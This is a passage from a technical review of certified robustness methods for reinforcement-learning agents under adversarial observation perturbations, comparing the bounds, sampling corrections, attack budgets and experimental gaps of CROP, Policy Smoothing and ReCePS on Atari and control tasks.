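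Suppose an attacker with an episode budget of 1 does nothing at the first step, watches which way the agent moves, and then pushes the second observation by 1 towards the same side. The agent repeats its first move with probability Φ(1), or 84%, so it wins only 16% of its games. An attacker who has to choose both perturbations in advance can lower the win rate only to 36%.

Suppose we plot the first noisy observation on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical. Without an attack, the points form a round cloud centred on the origin. The adaptive attacker moves the right half of this cloud up by 1 and the left half down by 1. The proof for classifiers compares a round cloud with a shifted copy of itself. Shifting the whole cloud cannot produce this shape, so the proof does not cover this attack. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a similar two-step example, in which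 the agent's action reveals something about the noise it drew.

### Reducing every attacker to one simple case

Policy Smoothing needs a proof that covers these attackers. In Kumar and colleagues' model, the attacker may know all the earlier noise but must choose each perturbation before the agent draws the noise for that observation. An attacker who could predict the noise could cancel it, so the agent must keep its random number generator secret.

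Many agents take several recent frames as input at once. Kumar and colleagues assume that the attacker can change each frame only when it first arrives, not after the agent has stored it in memory. The agent keeps the same noise on a frame for as long as it uses that frame.

Any event, such as winning a round, has some probability p when nobody attacks. The proof gives the lowest value to which an attacker with episode budget B could reduce that probability, over all possible games and policies.

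The first step is to remove the attacker's own randomness. Suppose an attacker chooses between two perturbations by tossing a coin. The agent's chance of winning is then the average of its chances under each, so the attacker does at least as well by always using the more damaging one. Applying this argument at every step turns any random attacker into a deterministic one that is at least as strong. The deterministic attacker can still react to earlier events.

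The next tool is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 for testing statistical hypotheses. Among all events that have probability p without the attack, it shows how to find one with the lowest probability under attack. An event here is a set of possible episode records, each listing every state, action and noisy observation. The attack makes some records more likely and others less likely. The worst-case event is built by adding records in order, starting with those whose likelihood falls by the largest factor, until their total probability without the attack is p.

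In a game, this worst event could have a very complicated shape, but the calculation becomes simpler because the environment cancels out. The agent's actions depend on its noisy observations, wherever the changes in them come from. Given the same record so far, the next state therefore has the same probability with or without an attacker. Write δₜ for the perturbation at step t and xₜ for the total change to that observation, including the noise. The ratio of the two likelihoods is then

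exp[Σₜ (2xₜ·δₜ − ‖δₜ‖₂²) / 2σ²]

It does not involve the reward, the rules of the game or any property of the neural network, so the theorem applies to any policy and any environment, including one in which the next state depends on the whole history.

Kumar and colleagues then prove their adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma by working backwards from the end of the episode. They first let the attacker use all its remaining budget on the last perturbation, since in the worst case a longer perturbation does at least as much damage. Once the history up to the last step is known, that perturbation is a fixed vector. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so only the vector's length affects the worst-case probability. They can therefore rotate the vector so that it changes only one coordinate of the last observation.

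Suppose B is 5 and the attacker adds a perturbation of size 3 at the second-to-last step. That leaves √(5² − 3²) = 4 for the last step. Together, the two perturbations form a vector of length 5. Rotating this vector so that all 5 units fall on one number of the earlier observation, and none on the last observation, doesn't change the worst-case probability. Repeating the argument step by step moves the whole budget into the first number of the first observation.

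After that, the problem involves a single Gaussian variable. In the worst event, the total change to that first number lies below a cutoff, and the cutoff must be σΦ⁻¹(p) for the event to have probability p without an attack. The attacker moves the centre of the noise by B towards and past the cutoff. This gives the theorem:

probability under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

For a round of Pong with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the result is a certified bound on the expected return. The table shows how this bound falls as the episode budget grows.

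| Win rate without an attack | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

At B = 3σ, an agent that loses one round in 1,000 has a certified win rate above one half, while an agent that loses one in 20 has a very low one. A small improvement in the win rate under noise can therefore raise the bound a great deal, which is one reason Kumar and colleagues train their agents with the same noise they use at test time.

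The attacker at the end of the proof is only a mathematical device. In a real game, changing a single pixel of the first frame would usually achieve very little. The theorem gives a value that no attack can go below. In the two-move game above, that value is 0.16, exactly what the adaptive attacker achieved. Kumar and colleagues also construct a one-step game in which an attack reaches the bound.

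### What the theorem implies for CROP-GRE

If B equals ε√H, the theorem contains the same shift as the percentile bound. Kumar and colleagues note that their analysis also shows that an attacker can raise a probability p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + B/σ). Applying this limit to the event that the return is at most y gives exactly the percentile bound of Wu and colleagues.

The percentile bound should therefore also hold against adaptive attackers, though Wu and colleagues do not claim this. Both methods certify the same kind of policy, with one draw of noise per observation, and an adaptive attacker who changes each observation by at most ε still stays within a total budget of ε√H. The only added condition is that the attacker cannot predict the noise. The expectation bound should hold too, since under the theorem a probability falls by at most 0.4B/σ, and the expectation bound allows for twice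 that loss.

Adapting can still help an attacker. In the two-move game, it reduced the win rate from 36% to 16%. In other games, though, an attacker who plans everything in advance can do the greatest damage the theorem allows. A bound that has to hold for every game must therefore be the same for both kinds of attacker.

A later paper, *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), uses the adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma to certify returns. Sun and colleagues' reward bound has the same shift, with B as the budget for the whole trajectory, but they adapt their proof from earlier work by Chiang and colleagues, as Wu and colleagues did for the percentile bound. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) also combines Gaussian noise with an episode-wide budget, but bounds an exponential utility of the reward instead of the mean.

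### From probabilities to mean reward

The theorem bounds the probability of a single event, while most games have more than two possible returns. Kumar and colleagues get from one to the other through the distribution function F(x), which is the probability that the return is at most x. The mean of any return can be written as

E[return] = ∫₀^∞ (1 − F(x)) dx − ∫₋∞^0 F(x) dx

If the return is a non-negative whole number, this formula computes the mean by adding the probability of scoring at least 1, the probability of scoring at least 2, and so on. For example, if 95% of episodes score at least 1, the first term adds 0.95 to the mean.

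The theorem applies to each of these probabilities because each describes an event that either happens or does not. In the invented game with scores from 0 to 3, the probabilities without an attack are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60. At B = σ, they cannot fall below 0.91, 0.74 and 0.23, which add up to a certified mean of 1.88. The next table compares this bound with those of CROP-GRE, leaving out sampling error.

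| Total budget (B or ε√H) | Mean, from the distribution of returns | Mean, from the expectation bound | Median, from the percentile bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 1.88 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2σ | 1.03 | Vacuous | 1 |
| 3σ | 0.34 | Vacuous | 0 |

The expectation bound is much lower because it uses only the average score and the possible range. Correcting its constant would raise it from 0.15 to 1.34 at B = σ. Rescaling the mean to between 0 and 1 and shifting it with Φ, as CROP-LoAct does with Q-values, would give 1.53. The remaining improvement, to 1.88, comes from knowing how the scores are distributed, which can raise the bound but never lower it. An agent that scores 3 in about 85% of episodes and 0 in the rest would have the same mean of 2.54, but its certificate would be 1.53.

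### Corrections for a limited number of episodes

Kumar and colleagues can only estimate F from the episodes they play. One way to allow for the error is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With m episodes and a permitted error probability of α, the true distribution function differs from the observed one by at most

√(ln(2/α) / 2m)

at every possible score at once. For 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, this is 0.0136. The program adds the margin to the observed share of episodes at or below each score, applies the theorem to the result and then computes the mean.

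Calculating the certificate also requires the lowest return that the game allows. Even if every observed episode went well, the margin leaves a probability of 0.0136 that the return is worse than any observed, and the calculation must use the lowest possible return for that case. At B = 2σ, an attacker could raise this probability to as much as 0.42 under the theorem.

The Clopper–Pearson method instead computes a confidence limit for one probability at a time, directly from the binomial distribution. Its margin shrinks when the observed share is close to 0 or 1. If an agent wins all of its 10,000 rounds, the method gives a lower bound of 0.9997 on the true win rate with 95% confidence, while the DKW inequality gives only 0.986. The shift in the theorem turns this small difference into a large one between the certified bounds.

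| Episode budget | Certified win rate with DKW | Certified win rate with Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 2σ | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 3σ | 0.21 | 0.67 |

If the program could play infinitely many episodes, an agent that never loses under noise would have a certified win rate of 1 at every budget, so the whole shortfall in the table is due to sampling. With a million episodes, the Clopper–Pearson bound at 3σ would be 0.94 and the DKW bound 0.50, but playing them would take about five days at the speed Kumar and colleagues report. The sampling corrections matter much less for an agent with an observed win rate of 95%. At 3σ, they lower its bound from 0.09 to 0.08 with Clopper–Pearson and to 0.07 with DKW.

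The two corrections can be compared on CartPole, where the certificate needs many probabilities. The agent earns one point per step until the pole falls, so the probability of earning the point at step t equals the probability that the total return is at least t. Kumar and colleagues estimate this probability separately for each of the 200 steps, apply the theorem to each estimate, and add the results. The calculation is the same as with the distribution function, except that it uses Clopper–Pearson limits instead of the DKW margin.

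For a step that the agent reaches in half of the episodes, the Clopper–Pearson margin at the required 99.975% confidence is about 0.017, wider than the DKW margin of 0.0136. The Clopper–Pearson margin becomes narrower than the DKW margin once the agent reaches the step in more than about 80% of episodes. If the agent reached all 200 steps in every episode, Clopper–Pearson would give a limit of 0.9992 at each step, compared with 0.986 from DKW. Kumar and colleagues found that Clopper–Pearson gave slightly better certificates on CartPole.

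## How large are the attacks that the certificates cover?

The smoothing certificates depend on the ratio of attack size to noise level, so a bound that holds up to 3σ may cover severe attacks or only negligible ones, depending on σ. Comparing the certificates with the ℓ∞ budgets of attack experiments requires a common norm, and ℓ2 is the most convenient because most of the certificates already use it.

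### One brightness level per pixel

On Atari games, an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255 per pixel is a natural reference, because the SA-DQN and RADIAL-RL agents that Wu and colleagues tested were trained against changes of up to that size. Kumar and colleagues use grey-scale frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 7,056 pixels each. If an attacker changes every pixel in a frame by 1/255, the perturbation has an ℓ2 size of √7056/255, or about 0.33. Over 500 frames, the combined perturbation has an ℓ2 size of 0.33 × √500, or about 7.4.

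The ℓ2 size of an attack depends on the frame format. Wu and colleagues describe the Atari states as colour images of 210 × 160 pixels, with three numbers per pixel. If the attacker can change all 100,800 numbers, the same attack has an ℓ2 size of 1.25 per frame, almost four times its size in the smaller format. The calculations below assume the smaller format unless they mention colour.

### The ceiling of the percentile bound

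The percentile p′ that CROP-GRE looks up must be at least 0.0003. Otherwise the chance that all 10,000 sampled returns lie above it, (1 − p′)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, would exceed 5%. For the median, this gives the limit

ε√H ≤ 3.43σ

Wu and colleagues use 500 steps on Atari games, so the per-step budget ε can be at most 0.153σ. This figure follows from their settings, but they do not report it.

For Pong, Wu and colleagues recommend a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 for almost all agents. At 0.03, the certificates cover an ℓ2 change of at most 0.0046 per frame. Within that limit, an attacker who can only use whole brightness levels could change one pixel per frame by one level, but not two pixels. Wu and colleagues describe the limit as "usually sufficiently large", which is hard to reconcile with this result.

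| Noise level σ | Largest certifiable ε over 500 steps | Same ε spread over every pixel, in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 0.005 |
| 0.03 | 0.0046 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 2.15 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 4.0 | 0.61 | 1.9 |

Covering the 1/255 attack this way therefore takes a σ of about 2.15, or 8.1 for full-colour frames. Doubling the ceiling at a given σ would take about 900 billion episodes instead of 10,000.

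To guarantee a return in 90% of episodes instead of half, CROP-GRE would have to certify the 10th percentile, and it could then cover attacks of at most 0.096σ per step. At σ = 0.03 that is 0.0029, which is smaller than a change of one brightness level in one pixel.

Policy Smoothing has no fixed ceiling because its bound on the mean falls gradually as the attack grows, but its useful range is similar. If an agent wins all 10,000 sampled rounds, its certified win rate falls to one half at B = 3.43σ, the same multiple of σ as for the median. A round of Pong lasts about 100 steps, so the 1/255 attack requires an episode budget of 3.3. Even this agent would need a σ of 0.96 to keep a certified win rate of one half against that attack. A full game has at least 21 rounds, or roughly 2,100 steps, and would require a σ of about 4.4.

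### The cost of changing norms

Part of this difficulty comes from the conversion. The 1/255 attacks form a box, and the ℓ2 certificate has to cover the smallest ball that contains it. That ball has a radius of 0.33, so it also contains attacks that change one pixel by 84 brightness levels, although the original limit was one level per pixel. Some attacks in the ball would even make pixels darker than black or brighter than white. An agent could therefore withstand every 1/255 attack and still have a vacuous bound at ε = 0.33.

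Propagating bounds through the network avoids the conversion, but bounding the return then requires a search. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* extends smoothing to ℓp norms, which replace the squares in the ℓ2 norm with p-th powers. The extension requires a finite p, so it excludes ℓ∞.

### Where the tree search reaches further

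The certified radius of a single action does not shrink by a factor of √H. With 10,000 noisy copies and the confidence level used by Wu and colleagues, it can be as large as 2.25σ, about 15 times the largest radius the percentile bound can certify over 500 steps. An action reaches this limit only if its average Q-value is at the top of the value range and every alternative's is at the bottom, so real radii are usually much smaller.

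On Freeway, the certificate from CROP-LoRE, the tree search by Wu and colleagues, covers the 1/255 attack. It certifies a return of 1 for a RADIAL-RL agent at ε = 1.5 with σ = 1.5. An attack of that size can change every pixel by 4.6 brightness levels on an 84 × 84 frame, or by 1.2 levels on a full-colour frame. At the same noise level, the percentile bound can't certify anything beyond ε = 0.23. However, the tree search covers only 200 steps from one start state, and a return of 1 is just above the minimum of 0.

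The search does not help much on Pong. At σ = 0.03, no action can have a radius above 0.067, a fifth of the radius needed to cover the 1/255 attack. For attacks larger than 0.067, the search must assume that the attacker controls every action, so its bound is the return from the worst possible sequence of moves. Wu and colleagues obtained non-zero bounds on Pong only with little noise and for a narrow range of small attacks.

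### What the noise costs

Suppose that noise makes an invented agent play worse, so that it wins 99% of its rounds at σ = 0.5, 95% at σ = 1 and 70% at σ = 2. Leaving out sampling error, Kumar and colleagues' theorem gives these certified win rates:

| Noise level σ | No attack | B = 0.2 | B = 1 | B = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

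Each noise level gives the highest bound for one of the three attack sizes. The highest bound for the largest attack comes from σ = 2, but at that noise level the agent loses 30% of its rounds even without an attack.

How quickly real agents lose reward depends on the game and their training. On Freeway, Wu and colleagues found that RADIAL-RL and two versions of SA-DQN kept their clean return (the return without an attack) at noise levels σ as high as 4.0. A standard agent, one trained with a little Gaussian noise, and one trained on attacked frames all lost reward quickly as σ rose. The best σ was about 0.1 for the standard agent and the one trained with Gaussian noise.

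The results for σ up to 4.0 apply to agents that average their Q-values, which cancels much of the noise. The agents that CROP-GRE certifies act on a single noisy copy of each observation and may do worse at the same σ. There is indirect evidence that the three robust agents also perform well on single copies, since their percentile bounds on Freeway hardly fell as Wu and colleagues raised σ and ε together. But the main comparison stops at σ = 1.0, less than half of what the 1/255 attack requires.

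On Pong, the recommended σ range of 0.01 to 0.03 probably reflects how the agents trained more than how much information the noise hides. A σ of 0.03 is about eight brightness levels, so white and black pixels are still easy to tell apart. At a σ of 2.15, the best possible guess at whether a single noisy pixel is white or black would be right 59% of the time. Averaging over an object of 100 pixels would raise this to 99%, so large objects could remain visible while a small ball disappeared.

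Wu and colleagues took several of their agents from earlier work, and their noise-trained agent trained at a σ of only 0.005. Kumar and colleagues train their agents with the same noise they use at test time, and Sun and colleagues' S-DQN agents, which have a denoiser, play Pong at a σ of 0.1. Training agents to handle noise can therefore raise the largest usable σ several times over, though 0.1 is still far below 2.15.

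Such training can be unreliable. On Freeway, the results were unstable, so Kumar and colleagues trained five agents at every noise level and chose the one with the best validation scores. On CartPole and Mountain Car, some agents reached a perfect score in a validation round during training. But each round had only ten episodes, so a perfect score shows only that the true success rate is at least 74%, at 95% confidence.

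### Positions, angles and speeds

Observations in the control tasks contain only a few numbers, so converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 introduces a much smaller factor. It is at most 2 for the four numbers in a CartPole observation, compared with 84 for an Atari frame. Attack sizes are still hard to interpret, because the numbers in an observation measure different things.

On CartPole, Wu and colleagues used noise levels up to 0.1 and did not rescale the observations. Over 200 steps, the percentile bound then has a ceiling of ε = 0.024. This ℓ2 budget gives equal weight to the same numerical change in position or angle. An attacker could use it to shift the cart's apparent position by 0.024, which is only 1% of the distance from the centre to the edge of the track, or to change the pole's apparent angle by 0.024 radians, which is more than a tenth of the angle at which the episode ends.

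The noise also affects some state variables much more than others. In Mountain Car, the position ranges from −1.2 to 0.6, while the speed never exceeds 0.07. Noise with a σ of 0.1 would blur the position slightly but swamp the speed. Kumar and colleagues' agents see five frames at once, so they can still estimate the speed from the change in position.

CARRL, which chooses the action with the highest guaranteed Q-value, provides a benchmark for these tasks. Wu and colleagues configured it for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.1 per step on CartPole and 0.05 on Highway. On CartPole, the percentile bound covers less than a quarter of that budget at their highest noise level. On Highway, an episode has only 30 steps, so a σ of 0.08 covers the budget, and they tested values up to 1.0. Kumar and colleagues tested σ up to 0.8 on CartPole. At that level, the bound for a perfect agent would fall to one half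 at B = 2.7, which covers a per-step budget of 0.19.

### Other norms and attacks on actions

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) certifies the mean return under episode budgets in other norms. It measures how far an attack can shift the distribution of noisy episodes, then computes the lowest mean return possible under a shift of that size.

One of Mu and colleagues' certificates uses the ℓ1 norm, the sum of all absolute changes. Kumar and colleagues' theorem for an ℓ2 budget B already covers every attack with an ℓ1 budget of B, because the ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is never larger than its ℓ1 norm. The theorem also gives a bound at least as high, apart from sampling error. Mu and colleagues measure the shift by the total variation distance, which for Gaussian noise is at most 2Φ(B/(2σ)) − 1. (Their paper puts the −1 inside the brackets and squares σ, which would give a distance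 of 0.32 even without an attack.) At B = σ the correct distance is 0.38, so their method guarantees only 57% for a policy that wins 95% of the time without an attack, whereas the ℓ2 theorem guarantees 74%.

Their certificate for attacks on actions covers a new kind of budget, the number of actions that the attacker may change in an episode (the ℓ0 norm). Gaussian noise on the observations cannot protect against these attacks, so the agent has to choose its actions partly at random. At each step, it takes its preferred action with high probability and a different one otherwise.

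Such randomness can cover only a few changes. Suppose an agent with two actions departs from its preference 10% of the time and wins 99% of its games. An attacker who reverses its preference at one step could lower the win rate to 91%, and reversing it at two steps could lower the rate to 19%. The rate falls to 19% if the agent loses only when it makes the wrong move at both steps, which happens in 1% of games without the attack and 81% with it. If the agent departed from its preference 20% of the time and still won 99% of its games, two reversals could lower its win rate only to 84%, but winning that often would be much harder with so many random moves.

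### What each certificate covers

The table lists the settings in which the authors tested each certificate.

| Certificate | Attack on | Budget | Agent's actions | Environments (number of steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROP-LoAct, for single actions | Observations | ℓ2, per step | Discrete | Pong and Freeway (500), CartPole (200), Highway (30) |
| CROP-GRE, for the mean or a percentile | Observations | ℓ2, per step | Discrete | Pong and Freeway (500), CartPole (200), Highway (30) |
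| CROP-LoRE, for one start state | Observations | ℓ2, per step | Discrete | Pong and Freeway (200), CartPole and Highway (10) |
| Policy Smoothing, for the mean | Observations | ℓ2, per episode | Discrete or continuous | One-round Pong (about 100), full Pong, Freeway (250), CartPole (200), Mountain Car (999) |
| ReCePS, for the mean | Observations | ℓ2 or ℓ1, per episode | Discrete or continuous | CartPole, Freeway, Mountain Car |
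| ReCePS, for the mean | Actions | ℓ0, per episode | Discrete | CartPole and others |

The CROP certificates cover the 1/255 attack on Freeway but not on Pong at the recommended noise levels. None of the three groups tested simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine, such as Hopper, although these are common targets in attack experiments.

The same arithmetic shows why such robots are difficult to certify. Hopper's observation has 11 numbers, and an episode can last 1,000 steps. If an attacker can change each number by up to ε, the total ℓ2 budget is ε√11,000, or about 105ε, and a certified median requires noise with a standard deviation σ of about 31ε. If the observations are rescaled so that each number has a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can change each by 0.1, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 3, three times that of the readings the robot uses to balance.

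## How far apart are certified and attacked returns in the experiments?

Wu and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both attacked the agents they had certified. The gap between certified and attacked returns depends heavily on the type of bound. It is often zero for the tree search, but ranges from moderate to very large for the bounds on whole noisy episodes. Both groups present most of these results as plots with few exact values, so many of the gaps can only be estimated.

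### Nine training methods under a simple attack

Wu and colleagues tested agents trained with nine methods: standard training, training with Gaussian noise, training on attacked frames, two versions of SA-DQN, RADIAL-RL, CARRL, NoisyNet and GradDQN. NoisyNet adds random noise to the network's weights. GradDQN trains on attacked observations and maximises the average of the worst returns instead of the average of all returns.

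The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes a gradient, which shows how a small change to each number in the observation would affect the network's output, and moves the observation a short distance in the most damaging direction. If the total change is now longer than the per-step budget ε, the attack shrinks it back to length ε (the projection). Wu and colleagues run 10 of these iterations on every observation in the episode.

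PGD works on one observation at a time. It can find a change that alters the agent's current action, but it doesn't search for the sequence of changes that would most reduce reward over the whole game. Wu and colleagues write that their attacks were "only for the demonstration purpose", since a certificate holds whatever the attacker does. A large gap in their experiments is therefore weak evidence that a bound is loose.

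The tree search comparison uses one attack run for each agent and noise level, from the certified start state. The random seed fixes all chance events in these runs, so a single run gives a fair comparison.

### The gap for each bound

The three reward bounds apply to different policies, horizons and attack sizes, which matters when comparing their gaps. The attack sizes in the table are approximate and come from the Freeway experiments with noise level σ = 1.0.

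| Bound | Policy | Steps on Atari games | Largest attack ε | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation bound | One noisy copy per step | 500 | 0.15 | Very large |
| Percentile bound (median) | One noisy copy per step | 500 | 0.15 | Moderate |
| Tree search | Q-values averaged over noisy copies | 200 | 1.5 | Zero over a wide range |

The expectation bound is so low that we learn nothing about it by attacking the agent. For the largest attack the percentile bound can certify, the expectation bound subtracts 2.7 times the reward range, which is 115 points on Pong. The Pong plots extend down to about −120, although no agent can score below −21. On Freeway, where the player earns a point for each road crossing, the plots extend down to about −80, although the score cannot be negative.

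Wu and colleagues note that no attacked return fell below its certified bound, and they take this as validation of the bounds. This is a real check on the tree search, because an attacked return below the bound would have exposed an error in the proof or the program. The check could hardly fail for the expectation bound, since no attack could push the return on Freeway below a bound of −80.

The percentile bound is much closer to the attacked returns, but a small gap does not make the bound useful. On Pong at σ = 0.1, the certified and attacked medians of all the agents seem to lie between about −13 and −10. The gap is therefore at most a few points, but these agents are losing almost every rally. An agent that keeps missing the ball concedes a point about every 40 steps, twice as fast as the winning agents in the recordings score. The noise already makes the agents play so badly that an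 attack can lower their returns only a little.

The tree search has the smallest gap, even though the attacks are about ten times larger than those in the percentile comparison. This is partly because its agent averages away most of the noise and partly because its horizon is shorter. These results therefore don't show how much tighter the tree search's bound would be for the same policy over the same number of steps.

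On Pong, the tree search gives a non-zero bound only for a narrow range of small attacks. Outside that range, the bound is 0, so the gap equals the agent's return under attack. Even a perfect bound could only be about 2, because an agent has time to win only about two points in 200 steps.

Wu and colleagues conclude from the certificates that Freeway is a more stable game than Pong. That may be right, but a low certificate can also mean that the agents play badly under noise. Most of the paper's Pong agents play well only at noise levels of 0.03 or less, which limits the certificate even without an attack.

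In Highway, there is a clear gap between certified and attacked returns even for the tree search. For RADIAL-RL and CARRL with strong noise, Wu and colleagues call the gap "non-negligible" and suggest that either the attack or the bound could be improved. The horizon for this result is uncertain because the paper gives 10 steps, but the caption on the project's leaderboard, a website where Wu and colleagues publish their plots, gives 30.

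### When agents look equally robust under attack

Wu and colleagues also found that some methods had the same attacked return but very different certificates. They think this shows how important certification is. The conclusions we can draw about the agents depend on the value of the higher certificate.

Suppose two agents both have an attacked return of 2, with certified bounds of 2 and 0. The first agent's true worst case must be 2. The second agent's is between 0 and 2, so the second agent may be as robust as the first but cannot be more robust. If the bounds were 1 and 0 instead, either agent could have the higher worst case. The bounds might differ only because one network is easier to certify.

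### What a zero gap proves

Wu and colleagues say in their abstract that their certifications are "often tight". The evidence comes mainly from the tree search, where the certified and attacked returns are equal over a wide range of attack sizes. The claim does not hold for the expectation bound, which they call too loose to be useful.

A zero gap means that the bound is exact for that agent, start state, horizon and attack size, at the certificate's level of confidence.

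An exact bound can still be a poor test of the method. In an invented game with a minimum return of 0 and a return of 3 without an attack, a zero gap could arise in three ways:

| Certified bound | Attacked return | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | No permitted attack can lower the return, so even an attacker who did nothing would produce a zero gap |
| 2 | 2 | The attack does as much damage as possible, and the search finds exactly how much that is |
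| 0 | 0 | The attack does as much damage as possible, but a bound of 0 would hold without any proof |

The case with a return of 3 is a good result for the agent. If ε is smaller than every certified radius along the trajectory, no action can change, so the attack experiment adds no information and doesn't test whether the search handles changed actions well.

Some of the evidence on Freeway is probably of this kind. At σ = 1.0, the RADIAL-RL agent has a certified radius of about 1.6, and the tree-search comparison uses attacks up to roughly that size. In states with such a radius, no attack in the comparison could change the agent's action. We would therefore expect even a useless attack to show a zero gap over much of the range.

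The bound can also equal the unattacked return when some actions can change but none of the changes lowers the return. The search then has to follow the altered trajectories to establish that they lose no reward. Readers cannot tell this case from one in which no action can change by looking at the returns alone, but they could if papers also reported how many states in the tree have more than one possible action.

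The clearest evidence that a method is tight is a bound that matches the attacked return at an attack size where the bound is below the unattacked return but above the minimum. Wu and colleagues report that the certificates of both SA-DQN versions on Freeway are "quite tight" for large attacks, which may include such cases. However, Freeway has few possible returns. Over 200 steps, the bounds are whole numbers from 0 to 3, so the gap cannot exceed 3 points.

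On CartPole, the search covers only 10 steps. Even an attacker with complete control of the actions usually needs about nine steps to topple the pole, so it could take away only one or two of the agent's 10 points. The search tree contains only trajectories that can happen in the game, so the certified bound cannot fall much below 8 either. Wu and colleagues found a gap on CartPole only when the attacks were large, but the short horizon would have kept any gap small.

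The experiments therefore justify the tightness claim for many individual settings of the tree search, all with short horizons and one start state each, but not for full games. They show only that the percentile bound is much better than the expectation bound, since a gap remains and PGD is too weak to identify its cause.

### An attack that saves its budget

For their episode budget, Kumar and colleagues designed an attack that waits for moments when the agent's action matters.

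For each new observation, the attack looks up the Q-values of all actions in the true state. It targets only actions whose Q-value is at least a chosen threshold below the best action's. For each target, it changes the observation in small steps until the agent would take the target action or the budget runs out. It uses the reachable target with the lowest Q-value. If it cannot reach any target, it leaves the observation unchanged and saves the budget.

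The attack also stops as soon as the agent's choice changes, because a larger perturbation would do no further harm to an agent that acts without noise.

The search is more thorough than 10 steps of PGD. Each step is 0.01 long, and the search can take enough steps to move the perturbation twice the remaining budget. With a budget of 1, that is up to 200 steps for each target action.

The agents also remember earlier frames, some of which the attacker has already altered. The attack therefore keeps both the true and altered versions of recent frames. It uses the true ones to estimate how harmful an action would be and the altered ones to predict what the agent will do.

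The best threshold depends on the game. On one-round Pong, where the return is 0 or 1, Kumar and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. For the CartPole agent that sees five frames, they tried values from 4 to 10. For each budget, they report the threshold that gave the lowest average return. Choosing the lowest of several noisy averages makes the attack look slightly stronger than it is. With three equally good thresholds, a true win rate of 50% and 1,000 episodes per threshold, this would understate the agent's win rate by about one percentage point.

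Mountain Car needs a different attack because its actions are continuous, so there is no list of target actions. One network chooses the acceleration and another estimates its Q-value. The attack looks for a change to the observation that minimises this Q-value plus a penalty proportional to the squared length of the change. With this penalty, the attack tends to use much of its budget only when the predicted harm is large.

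This attack takes 20 to 44 seconds per episode, compared with about a second for one-round Pong. Kumar and colleagues ran it for 250 episodes instead of 1,000, which doubles the standard error, from 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points if the car arrives half the time.

### Certified agents against undefended agents

On one-round Pong and CartPole, the attacks pushed the undefended agent's return below the smoothed agent's certified bound. This allows a firm comparison of the two policies:

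worst case of the undefended agent ≤ its attacked return < certified bound of the smoothed agent ≤ worst case of the smoothed agent

The smoothed agent therefore has the better worst case at those budgets, apart from sampling error. A stronger attack would only lower the undefended agent's return, and a tighter certificate would only raise the smoothed agent's bound, so neither could reverse the result. Most comparisons between defences are less secure because they compare one attacked return with another.

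The result depends on which undefended agent is used for comparison. In CartPole, a single observation, or frame, contains everything the agent needs, but the main experiment gives the agent five, so the attacker can influence 20 numbers instead of four. Kumar and colleagues found that the undefended five-frame agent was much more vulnerable than a single-frame one, which made it an easier baseline to beat. They therefore repeated the comparison with single-frame agents, and the smoothed agent's bound was still higher than the undefended agent's attacked return when the attacks were large.

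They call a certificate "non-vacuous" if it passes this test, which is stricter than requiring it to exceed the lowest possible return. Their certificates fail the test in full-length Pong.

### Attacks on the smoothed agents

Kumar and colleagues also attacked the smoothed agents, which allows a direct comparison with the certificates. They used the same method but replaced every Q-value with its average over 128 noisy copies of the observation. The attack keeps the same 128 noise samples throughout its search for a perturbation so that the averages do not fluctuate between steps. For earlier frames, it uses the noise the agent added, since those frames are already in the agent's memory.

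Under attack, the smoothed agents earned far higher returns than their certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because a smoothed agent is harder to attack than a smoothed classifier. The classifier's output is based on an average over many noisy copies of the input, so an attack that changes the average can change the output. The agent chooses each action from a single noisy copy, so it may not take the target action even when that action has the highest average Q-value.

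The early stopping rule makes this problem worse. Stopping as soon as the chosen action changes saves budget without weakening the attack on an undefended agent. But against a smoothed agent, the attack stops when the average Q-values of the two actions are about equal. If the difference between the Q-values changes linearly with the observation, a single noisy draw leads to the target action only half the time. Pushing the observation further by σ in the same direction would raise this to 84%, but the early stopping rule leaves that budget for later.

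This rule alone could produce a large gap. In the one-step game where Kumar and colleagues' certificate is exact, the agent wins if the first number in its noisy observation stays below a cutoff. If it wins 95% of the time without an attack, and the difference between its Q-values changes linearly with that number, an attacker has to shift the observation by 1.64σ before the average Q-values cross. An attack with a smaller budget finds no reachable target and does nothing, while one with a larger budget stops at the crossing.

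| Budget B | Certified win rate and true worst case | Win rate under the attack |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 2σ | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 3σ | 0.09 | 0.50 |

The attack makes the agent look far more robust than its certificate guarantees at every budget in the table, although the certificate could not be any higher. At B = σ, the attack does no damage, while the best possible attack would reduce the agent's performance by 21 percentage points.

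Real games last longer, so the attacker can spend the remaining budget on later frames and may lose less by stopping early. The certificates may also be loose in those games, but the smoothed agents' good returns under this attack are not strong evidence that they are. Repeating the experiment with an attack that keeps pushing after the averages cross would show how much of the gap comes from the stopping rule.

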